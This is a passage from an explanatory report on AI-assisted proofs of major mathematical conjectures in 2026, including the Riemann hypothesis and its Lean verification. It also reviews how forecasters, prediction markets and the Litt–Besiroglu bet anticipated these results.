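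The farther the zeros can lie from the line, the more irregular the primes can be. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the number of primes up to *x* differs from its expected value by at most about *x* to the power *θ*, ignoring smaller factors. For *x* = 10¹⁶, the quasi-Riemann result (*θ* = ⅞) limits the error to about 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis (*θ* = ½) would limit it to about 10⁸. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences follow from the quasi-Riemann result.

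The quasi-Riemann proof combined known ideas in a surprising way, although mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts. Some of its techniques came from Radziwiłł and from Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, so they were well placed to explain it. Within two weeks, they and other number theorists had worked through the argument. It is therefore better understood than the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which came from the same company on the same day.

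### The Riemann hypothesis

In a paper dated 10 August 2026, Claude raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic listed Claude as the author and credited it with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge took responsibility for communicating the result. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect the paper's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

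On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published the proof only as Lean code. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers found about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code and no comments. Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to release it.

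The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions. These relatives of the zeta function describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where each number is four more than the last. The proof doesn't cover the much broader families of functions for which mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

#### What Alpöge and Claude each did

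Alpöge's note is the only detailed account of how the work was divided. He had planned to attack the problem since he was a student, and his timeline covers 6 October to 16 November. The work started from the method Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method uses polynomials that have repeated zeros at the same point. This repetition, called multiplicity, has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers.

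Alpöge says he chose the line of attack. He had seen how two ideas might combine in a much simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right analogous setting for the real problem. Claude then found a replacement for multiplicity using theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. To study primes up to *X*, Claude proposed applying a chain of about √*X* theta lifts. Alpöge says this step would most astonish other mathematicians, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also says that he has little mastery of the type of symmetric function involved and that parts of his account paraphrase Claude's summary.

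He also gives OpenAI some credit, because one of its earlier published results reminded him of Stepanov's method, and that helped him see that the problem might be solvable.

The work was a collaboration between Alpöge, an expert who picked a promising direction, and Claude, which supplied the decisive step and much of the technical knowledge. They worked on it for about six weeks. This account of who did what relies on Alpöge's word, and he works for the company that makes Claude. The company listed its shares the day before he posted the note, but he rejects the cynical explanation of the timing. He also had reason to claim more credit than he did, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about the greatest honour a number theorist could hope for.

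#### How the argument runs

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the Lean code, divides the proof into one very hard estimate and two easier steps. The estimate concerns combinations of sums like this one, which compares a weighted count of primes with its expected value:

*G*(*x*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*x*/*n* − 1) − *x* log *x* + (1 + *γ*)*x*

The sum runs over whole numbers *n* up to *x*. Here Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p* and zero otherwise, and *γ* is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The terms after the sum cancel its expected size, so *G*(*x*) measures how irregularly the primes are distributed. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, *G*(*x*) is never much larger than a small multiple of √*x*.

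Most of the work, including the chains of theta lifts, goes into showing that these combinations stay below roughly *x* to the power ½ for every *x* in certain long intervals, and that such intervals exist arbitrarily far out. This is only an upper bound, and it doesn't cover the gaps between the intervals, but it is enough for the second step. A zero to the right of the critical line would make the sums exceed this bound somewhere in one of those intervals, so no such zero exists.

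The last step uses a symmetry known to Riemann: if *s* is a nontrivial zero, so is 1 − *s*. A zero to the left of the line would therefore have a partner to the right. The second step ruled those out, so all the nontrivial zeros must be on the line.

#### How people checked 17 million lines

Mathematicians usually take months to check a proof of a major theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a proof of the hypothesis after about a day. The communities tested four things.

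The first check was of the statement, for which Alpöge had used mathlib's own version. Next, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent programs then confirmed that the final theorem was exactly mathlib's statement. Finally, several kernels written in different programming languages checked the logic. Two of these kernels come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false argument. The kernels worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original couldn't have interfered.

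Individual mathematicians ran their own checks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the proof used an unmodified copy of mathlib and assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent kernel accepted the whole proof in less than half an hour. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo got the same result on different computers.

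Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six kernels he tried accepted the shorter proof in a five-hour run. Most of the original was repetition that the AI had not tidied up, so its length was not a measure of the theorem's difficulty.

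Understanding why the Riemann hypothesis is true will take longer than checking the proof did. Maier wrote on 22 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with help from three AI systems. Its second draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it didn't prove outright. Tao ranked the three announcements of 20 November by how well people had digested them, and put the Riemann proof last.

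### Complexity theory, Yang–Mills and the problems still open

AI settled several central questions in theoretical computer science during the same month. One was a 2009 conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. It implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data, at least if one counts only how often the computer looks at the data. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that most experts already believed this.

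On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which researchers have treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. The problem compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant adds and subtracts many products of entries, while the permanent adds the same products without subtracting any. The determinant has a shortcut whose number of steps is at most a fixed power of the grid's width *n*. Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, and Anthropic's proof confirms it. The proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least about *n* to the power (log *n*)^⅓ steps, up to a constant in the exponent, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. OpenAI published its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking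 wine in my kitchen*, notes that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so a very large gap remains between that method and the proven minimum.

The next day OpenAI settled how fast computers can multiply matrices, which are also grids of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ steps, so doubling the width multiplies the work by 8. Volker Strassen found a method in the late 1960s that multiplies it by 7. OpenAI's October release had lowered the exponent to 9/4, which multiplies the work by about 4.8. The new proof shows that no method can have a lower exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the proof of a limit than by its value. He had often heard colleagues confidently say that the true exponent was 2, and he had expected proving anything higher to be nearly as hard as P versus NP.

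OpenAI also solved half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of this on 26 October. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it builds on, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). The other half, still open in late November, is to prove the "mass gap", which says that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

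On 2 December Google DeepMind added a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts how often different kinds of class group occur. A class group measures how badly unique factorization into primes fails in a given number system. A team of AI agents found the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems.

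Three of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were entirely unsolved at the end of November. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The Hodge conjecture concerns which features of a geometric shape come from polynomial equations. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture relates the number of rational solutions of certain cubic equations to the behaviour of a function similar to the zeta function. OpenAI has published partial results on the Hodge and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures.

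## Panel and market forecasts of AI solving famous open problems

Before 2026, most groups of forecasters expected AI to solve a famous open problem in the 2030s or later. OpenAI's agents then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis that November. Some of these forecasts were late for reasons other than misjudging AI. Some questions required much more than a correct proof to resolve, and some published figures included answers that people had given years earlier and never revised.

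### How LEAP collects its forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the members of LEAP, its expert panel, about the Millennium Prize Problems in August and September 2025. The organisers chose experts whom a policymaker might consult, and the monthly survey also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

People who agree to fill in a monthly survey about AI may think differently from those who decline. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. The organisers weight the answers to correct for both imbalances, but this changes the overall results very little.

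LEAP also pays more for accurate forecasts, using scoring rules like the Brier score. Earlier surveys, such as those Grace and colleagues have published since 2018, asked AI researchers to predict when AI would reach various milestones but paid them the same regardless of accuracy. LEAP's answers are still fairly quick judgements. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of about six questions, or about seven minutes each, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

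### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The experts disagreed widely:

| Deadline | Lowest quarter of experts | Median expert | Highest quarter | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% or less | 10% | 20% or more | 45% or more |
| End of 2030 | 10% or less | 20% | 50% or more | 65% or more |
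| End of 2040 | 30% or less | 60% | 81% or more | 95% or more |

The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%, and the experts' was 20.4%. The public gave similar answers, although it expected slower progress than the experts on most LEAP questions. If the chance of a solution is the same in every year of the 2030s, the experts' medians imply that the chance of a solution by a given year passes 50% in about 2037.

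The question resolves "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that a solution exists, and that it came from AI or from people who testify to substantial help from AI. For a joint solution, most of a panel of five mathematicians in the field must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without the AI. If the Clay Institute reports nothing, the question resolves "no". News reports don't count, so Quanta Magazine's announcement in September 2026 that AI had solved a Millennium problem did not settle the question.

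The recent proofs should easily meet the requirement for AI's contribution, since OpenAI's agents worked out the Navier–Stokes proof and, by Alpöge's account, Claude supplied the decisive step for the Riemann hypothesis. The harder requirement is that the Clay Institute report a solution in time.

### The two-year wait

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution, before the institute decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. The committee has no fixed deadline.

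The two years start with publication, not with the discovery or the Lean check. If a journal had published OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof on the last day of 2026, the prize could be awarded at the end of 2028 at the earliest. So if LEAP's question requires the prize, the 2027 version will resolve "no", even though AI solved the problem almost 16 months before the deadline.

The 2030 version could fail as well. The Poincaré conjecture is the only Millennium problem to have earned a prize, and the award came more than seven years after the solution. The same delay would put a Navier–Stokes prize in late 2033. The rules also allow the Clay Institute to withhold a prize if it can't decide who deserves the credit, which is a real possibility after the dispute between OpenAI and Tristan Buckmaster.

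However, LEAP's wording asks for a report that a solution has been found, which might not require a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of a "found and formally verified" proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of enormous historic significance. That could count as the required report, but the update also warns that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It defends the prize's unhurried evaluation and says that the principles behind the rules remain valid even though computers can now check proofs. On a strict reading, the Clay Institute has not yet said that anyone has solved the problem.

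The Forecasting Research Institute shares responsibility for resolving the question, so it will probably have to choose between these readings. It could reasonably choose either one.

### How one superforecaster reached 2%, 40% and 80%

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he begins by checking what each term in a question means. He took "solved" to mean solved according to the Clay Institute, looked up its rules and found the two-year wait. A "yes" by the end of 2027 would have needed a published solution by the end of 2025, so he answered 2%. He enjoys finding details like this because they let him safely give an extreme probability, which improves his Brier score.

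For the later dates, Mayland looked for a base rate. One solution in the 25 years since the prizes began would suggest about a 19% chance of another between the survey and the end of 2030, very close to the panel's median. He rejected this figure because the problems are much older than the prizes. He put their average age at about 100 years, so mathematicians had solved one of the seven in roughly 700 problem-years. At that rate, the chance of solving one of the remaining six by the end of 2030 is only 4% to 5%, including solutions found without AI.

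Mayland's forecast for 2030 was much higher than either base rate because of his views on AI. The biggest influence was a statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to judge whether this was a serious prediction or a boast. He was unsure how much weight to give test scores, although he thought the hardest problems in the FrontierMath test were a little closer to Millennium problems than olympiad questions are. He also considered Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. A problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for a century might therefore be less difficult for a computer.

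He settled on 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He then imagined that his forecast had turned out to be wrong, asked himself why, and concluded that he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it.

Under his own reading of the rules, a "yes" by the end of 2030 requires a journal to publish the solution by the end of 2028. His 40% forecast therefore implied at least a 40% chance that AI would help produce a published solution within about three and a half years of the survey. The implied chance was higher if he expected the Clay Institute to take longer than its two-year minimum.

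### Scoring LEAP under both readings

Because the resolution is uncertain, the table gives log scores in bits for both possible answers.

| Deadline | Forecaster | Probability | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Median expert | 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| End of 2027 | Mayland | 2% | 5.64 | 0.03 |
| End of 2030 | Median expert | 20% | 2.32 | 0.32 |
| End of 2030 | Mayland | 40% | 1.32 | 0.74 |
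| End of 2040 | Median expert | 60% | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| End of 2040 | Mayland | 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 |

Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 will score either almost perfectly or worse than the superforecasters who gave an olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, depending on a ruling about wording. Neither score would be much evidence of how well he judges AI, since he based the 2% on the rules.

The experts' 20% for 2030 is also ambiguous. An expert who thought AI had a 50% chance of solving a problem in time, and that the Clay Institute then had a 40% chance of confirming it by the deadline, would answer 20%. So would an expert who had never read the Clay rules and simply thought AI had a 20% chance. The panel included both kinds of expert. Many of the low forecasters said the two-year wait made the 2027 and 2030 deadlines almost impossible to meet whatever AI achieved, while at least a tenth of the experts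 gave 2027 a chance of 45% or more, which is hard to justify if the rules apply. Mayland suspected that the fine print might explain why the panel's forecasts were so far below his.

The 2040 forecasts better show what the experts thought about AI, because two years, or even seven, matter much less over 15 years. The median expert still saw a 40% chance that AI would not have substantially helped with any of the six problems by then, and a quarter of experts put that chance at 70% or more. OpenAI's agents solved one about a year after the survey, and the strict criterion explains little of the experts' error.

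The panel's FrontierMath forecasts support the same conclusion. The test's problems might take a mathematics PhD student several days, and the Clay Institute has no role in it. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 75% of the problems by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. Experts who thought AI would still fail on a quarter of these problems in 2030 were not expecting it to prove the Riemann hypothesis by then, however long the Clay Institute might take to recognize a proof.

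### The panel's reasons

The panel's written explanations show which beliefs about AI led to low forecasts. A mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could apply known techniques and get new results, but that "these results would be very easy for top working mathematicians". The first claim was fairly accurate, since the idea of using an outside force on the Navier–Stokes equations came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The second was wrong, because applying known techniques was enough to solve problems that top mathematicians had failed to solve.

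Other panelists thought AI would need an entirely new architecture, perhaps one that combined neural networks with logical rules. The systems that succeeded still worked by writing large amounts of text, either in teams of agents or in conversation with a mathematician, and used Lean to check the result.

One forecaster doubted that companies had enough economic incentive to build AI that could solve problems so much harder than most useful work. OpenAI spent several million dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes and doesn't intend to claim the prize, so prestige, or the wish to test a new model, seems to have been a sufficient incentive. Another forecaster gave at most a 60% chance that any of the problems could be solved at all. That doubt was about mathematics rather than AI, and it was reasonable for research problems in general, because some conjectures may have no proof.

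The high forecasters relied mainly on Hassabis's statement, the olympiad gold medals of July 2025 and rising FrontierMath scores. They also argued that mathematics suits AI because its answers can be checked. The low forecasters replied that an olympiad problem takes an afternoon and can be solved with known methods, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. That difference is real, but they gave it too much weight.

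### Metaculus on the Millennium problems

Forecasters on Metaculus answered several questions about the same problems, and their answers are hard to reconcile:

| Question | Date of forecast | Community forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one before July 2025 | Early 2025 | 0.8% | 75 |
| Anyone solves another before 2028 | Closed by early 2025 | 58% | 182 |
| AI solves the next one | Around the end of 2025 | 38% | 230 |
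| When someone solves the next one | Around the end of 2025 | September 2031 | 61 |
| When AI alone solves one and a journal publishes the proof | August 2025 | August 2035 | 18 |

Metaculus forecasters gave a low probability on *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. The forecast, which covered only months, proved right and scores about 0.01 bits.

The 58% forecast on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* looks like the best of the other forecasts, and would score 0.79 bits if a correct proof is enough. But it implies a median date before 2028, while a different group on the same site later gave a median of September 2031. New evidence about AI was unlikely to have pushed the date back that far in 2025, so the difference probably reflects different forecasters and perhaps different ideas of what "solved" means.

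*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gives a 38% chance that AI would solve the next problem, regardless of when. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts, that forecast has a log loss of 1.4 bits. In that case, forecasters who expected people to solve the next problem first underestimated how quickly AI would overtake them, and the time it took to solve the problem doesn't explain their error.

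Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) sets the strictest criterion. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish its proof. The Riemann proof seems to fail the first condition because Alpöge chose the approach. The Navier–Stokes result is less clear, because OpenAI's researchers moved agents between problems and passed the best ideas from one group to another. Both results are too recent for a journal to have refereed them.

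These conditions probably explain only part of the late median. Refereeing might take a few years, which would delay a 2026 proof's publication until around 2030. The forecasters also couldn't distinguish between early dates, because the question grouped everything before 2030 together. They gave that category 26.5% when the median was December 2035. If a qualifying paper appears before 2030, that forecast will score 1.9 bits.

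The question also had very few participants. In January 2025, the Metaculus median was December 2033, based on 14 forecasters. After three more people joined, the median forecast was two years later. It was still August 2035 with 18 forecasters in August 2025, the month after AI reached a gold-medal score at the olympiad. In such a small group, a couple of cautious newcomers can offset the effect of a year of AI progress on the median.

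### The Riemann hypothesis and outdated forecasts

Metaculus forecasters were even further off on the Riemann hypothesis. Their median was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and had moved to 2035 by the time of the proof, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) also gives 2035 as the median a few days before the announcement. A requirement of journal publication could explain a few of the nine years between 2026 and 2035, but not most of them.

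Outdated entries, which lose weight with age but stay in the community median, could account for more. For example, a question might have nine forecasters who each gave one date. Four active ones say 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2032. Five others answered years ago and said 2045, 2050, 2055, 2060 and 2070. The median is 2045, later than any active forecaster's date. If the person who said 2070 returns and changes it to 2029, the median drops 13 years to 2032, even though only one person has changed their mind.

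Giving recent forecasts more weight reduces the problem but does not remove it. If each active forecaster in the original example counts twice, the median is 2032, compared with 2029 for the active forecasters alone.

Mowshowitz thinks that people who were keeping up expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near as early as 2026. Prediction markets support this, because old opinions don't remain in a price in the same way. In June 2026, Coinrithm, a site that collects market prices, showed Manifold traders giving AI a 41.9% chance of resolving the hypothesis before 2035. That fits a Metaculus median in the 2040s and suggests that outdated entries were not the main reason the median was so late. The traders could still have been slow to correct the price, since a bet might take eight years to pay out.

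In February 2026, a much smaller Manifold market, Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, showed 75% on no proof, 20% on a collaboration between people and AI, and 3% on AI alone. The traders were right that a collaboration was the most likely way to get a proof. But the market required peer review and publication in a prestigious journal, so it could resolve to "no proof" even if someone had found a proof.

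People with access to the newest models didn't expect these results either. Noam Brown said of OpenAI's attempt on all the open Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). He and his colleagues had underestimated their own system, and neither outdated information nor the Clay rules explain their error.

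### An AI forecaster's answer of 0.05%

According to Mowshowitz, the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted an exchange in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The proof arrived, so the forecast receives a log-score penalty of 11 bits, twice the XPT superforecasters' penalty for their 2.3% forecast on olympiad gold.

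Claude's answer of 0.05% was too low, though the short window makes it look worse than it was, because any sensible forecast for 40 days would have been low. If a proof is equally likely at any time and the median date is nine years away, as on Metaculus, the chance in a given 40-day period is about 0.8%. That is 17 times Claude's answer, and above the level that Claude called miscalibrated. At a constant rate, 0.05% every 40 days implies a median wait of about 150 years, which nobody who had followed the results of September and October should have believed.

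When Claude reviewed its answer, it concluded that its biggest mistake was overlooking the fact that someone had asked the question as evidence. People rarely ask whether someone will prove a famous conjecture in the next 40 days unless they have heard something. If such a question is 100 times more likely when a proof already exists or is about to appear, Bayes' rule raises the probability from 0.05% to nearly 5%. The forecast would still have been poor, but its penalty would have fallen from 11 bits to about 4.4.

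Claude erred mainly because it had a wrong view of AI and was overconfident. The exchange doesn't show whether Claude knew about the latest proofs, so outdated information may also have contributed, which is a risk for any model that answers from its training data.

### The P versus NP market

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis immediately affected forecasts for problems that were still open. On Kalshi, a real-money exchange, the price of a contract on someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from about 5% to over 50% in a week. The writer Patrick McKenzie pointed this out in late November 2026, around the time of the proof that VP ≠ VNP.

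Going from 5% to 50% moves the odds from 1 to 19 to even, so for a trader who thought 5% was right, the week's news would have to be 19 times likelier if P versus NP is solved before 2028 than if it isn't. Results on other problems are probably not such strong evidence, even if one of them was a warm-up for P versus NP. More likely, the old price was too low, the new one is too high, or both. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction and thinks the price should have been above 5% before, but he has no strong opinion on the new price. He hadn't known the market existed until he saw McKenzie's post, which suggests that few people had been watching it and that the 5% was out of date.

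The prices for different deadlines also seem inconsistent with each other. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified result in the last 37 days of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered too high. If the chance before 2028 is 50%, these prices imply that a solution is about three times as likely on a day in late 2026 as on a day in 2027. Steady progress in AI could not justify that pattern, though a rumour of an imminent proof could. Mowshowitz thought the prices for deadlines from 2029 to 2035 were too low to be consistent with the others.

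Around the end of 2025, the median date for a solution to P versus NP among 21 forecasters on Metaculus was September 2072. Less than a year later, people betting real money gave even odds that it would be solved before 2028. The problem was still open at the end of November, so neither forecast has been scored yet.

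## Bets and predictions by named mathematicians and AI figures

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet that AI would not be able to write first-rate number theory papers on its own by 2030. He conceded in August 2026, more than three years early. The bet had written terms and a judge, so it can be compared closely with what AI has done. Other well-known people made predictions about research mathematics in essays, interviews and social media posts, but many are too vague to score.

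### The Litt–Besiroglu bet

The bet grew out of a thread on X in which Litt mocked exaggerated claims about AI ("When you want to smell a flower it'll smell for you"). According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he said in the discussion that models would probably be doing high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, expected it sooner and proposed a bet. Three years earlier, Besiroglu had bet on slow AI progress and lost.

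Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt staked $750. If *p* is the chance that AI succeeds, Besiroglu's expected gain in dollars is:

750*p* − 250(1 − *p*) = 1,000*p* − 250

This is zero when *p* is 25%, so Besiroglu had reason to accept if he thought the chance was higher, and Litt had reason to offer the odds if he thought it was lower. Neither stated an exact probability. Litt wrote at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030, but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own.

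Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms on Manifold in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. In March 2030, the best AI models must be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal in the field, published in 2025. They must do the research themselves, without detailed mathematical guidance, for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt decides whether they have succeeded.

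The bet doesn't require a journal to accept a paper, so slow refereeing can't delay the result as it can with the Clay Institute's prizes. But the standard of quality is less definite. Litt later described it as the level of "the best few papers" of 2025, which sounds stricter, since the *Annals* publishes around 40 papers a year.

Litt explained on Manifold that the bet was meant to test whether the best models would be better than top mathematicians at research. The budget was a rough guess at what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. One success would not be enough, because the models had to be able to repeat it, but he allowed an exception if an AI autonomously proved something like the Riemann hypothesis. Litt was judging the bet himself with $750 at stake, and said he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win if the outcome was unclear.

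Manifold traders were more optimistic than the odds required. They priced "yes" at 63% in October 2025, 56% that December and 63% again in April 2026. One sceptic put the probability below 10% because public models kept making serious mistakes on unusual research questions. Another agreed but was reluctant to bet, in case a company hid how much its staff had helped.

A third trader argued that a "yes" would practically mean a singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, was under way by 2030. At $100,000 each, a year's worth of *Annals* papers would cost $4 million. The trader guessed that 100 times as many papers, costing $400 million, would be worth more than all the mathematical research people do in a year. An AI company could easily afford that, and could spend similar sums on AI research. The argument depends on a system that can write some *Annals* papers also being able to write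 thousands more on whatever subjects mathematicians care about. Litt had made a similar assumption, and later called it one of his mistakes.

### How Litt changed his mind

Litt was still cautious after AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Willison (2025) quotes him asking whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answering "Obviously not." One of his reasons was that research takes much longer than solving an olympiad problem. He thought AI might lack long-term planning, consistency and enough training data, but added that some or all of these problems might be solved soon or might already have been solved.

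The proof came 16 months later. Strictly, his answer wasn't a failed forecast, because he denied only that a proof was *clearly* coming, gave no date or probability, and explicitly allowed for fast progress. Still, his answer would have led few readers to expect a proof by the end of the following year.

He was more precise on Epoch AI's podcast *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, where he discussed his prediction that AI might resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year. He meant conjectures that someone had stated in print and cared about, and that someone had ideally spent at least a few hours on. He thought existing models could already solve some of these given a million attempts, and that the prediction had arguably come true. Solving such a conjecture is far below the level of an *Annals* paper, so someone could expect AI to do it soon and still bet against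 Besiroglu.

By February 2026 Litt expected to lose his bet. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he wrote that he had misjudged even the models that already existed, and that this showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content. His July 2025 remarks fit that description. He still doubted that a language model could invent a concept as important as the scheme, a basic object of modern algebraic geometry, but he asked whether he could either.

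When Claude found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, Litt posted at 2 a.m. that he couldn't stop laughing, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. On 1 August OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten research problems, and Litt conceded within days.

He told Be Giant that the event "still has not happened" but that he expected it very soon. He had thought that an AI able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, and that it would need most of a human mathematician's skills. Instead, the models were doing excellent work in a small part of mathematics. Some of the skills they lacked had been easier to acquire than he expected, and others had proved unnecessary because the models were superhuman in other ways.

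That month Litt gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at OpenAI's offices. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* reports that he described a future without high-quality mathematical research or human experts, which he considered possible but unlikely. In under 18 months he had gone from mocking the idea that AI would replace mathematicians to warning them to prepare for it.

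### Which terms the 2026 results meet

Litt's concession settled who should pay, but it reflected his forecast and doesn't show that AI had met the terms. Later results make his decision look sound, although none clearly satisfies every condition. The table covers the main candidates since he conceded.

| Result | Number theory? | No detailed guidance? | Within $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More zeta zeros on the critical line (Claude, August) | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
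| Navier–Stokes with a force (OpenAI, September) | No | Mostly | No |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (OpenAI, October) | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Yes | No | Unclear |
| A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture (Google DeepMind, December) | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most important result, but it isn't the best match for Litt's exception, which was for an *autonomous* proof. Levent Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards the right setting. There is also no paper in the usual sense. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released Lean code instead of an article in English. He had said that a prose version exceeded 250,000 pages, but later admitted he was joking. The real length is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore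 (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, which is still too long for any journal to publish.

Claude's August result on the zeta function fits the rule about guidance better. The Washington Post reports that the Anthropic employee who started the work asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and followed up with prompts such as "keep going". These prompts offered encouragement, not mathematical advice. Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, calls the result significant progress on a related problem. Litt would have to judge whether it is as good as a typical *Annals* paper.

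A proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would be hard to reject on quality, since most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis follow from it. If OpenAI's staff gave little mathematical guidance and the computing was cheap enough, the proof would be the best single example.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns cost. The Navier–Stokes proof would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices, 65 times the bet's $100,000 budget. The budget may also have to cover failed attempts, since one reading proposed on Manifold was that the *expected* cost of getting a paper must be at most $100,000. Under that reading, a company that spends $50,000 on each attempt and succeeds one time in ten would spend $500,000 per paper. However, the bet was about the models of March 2030, which left more than three years for prices to fall.

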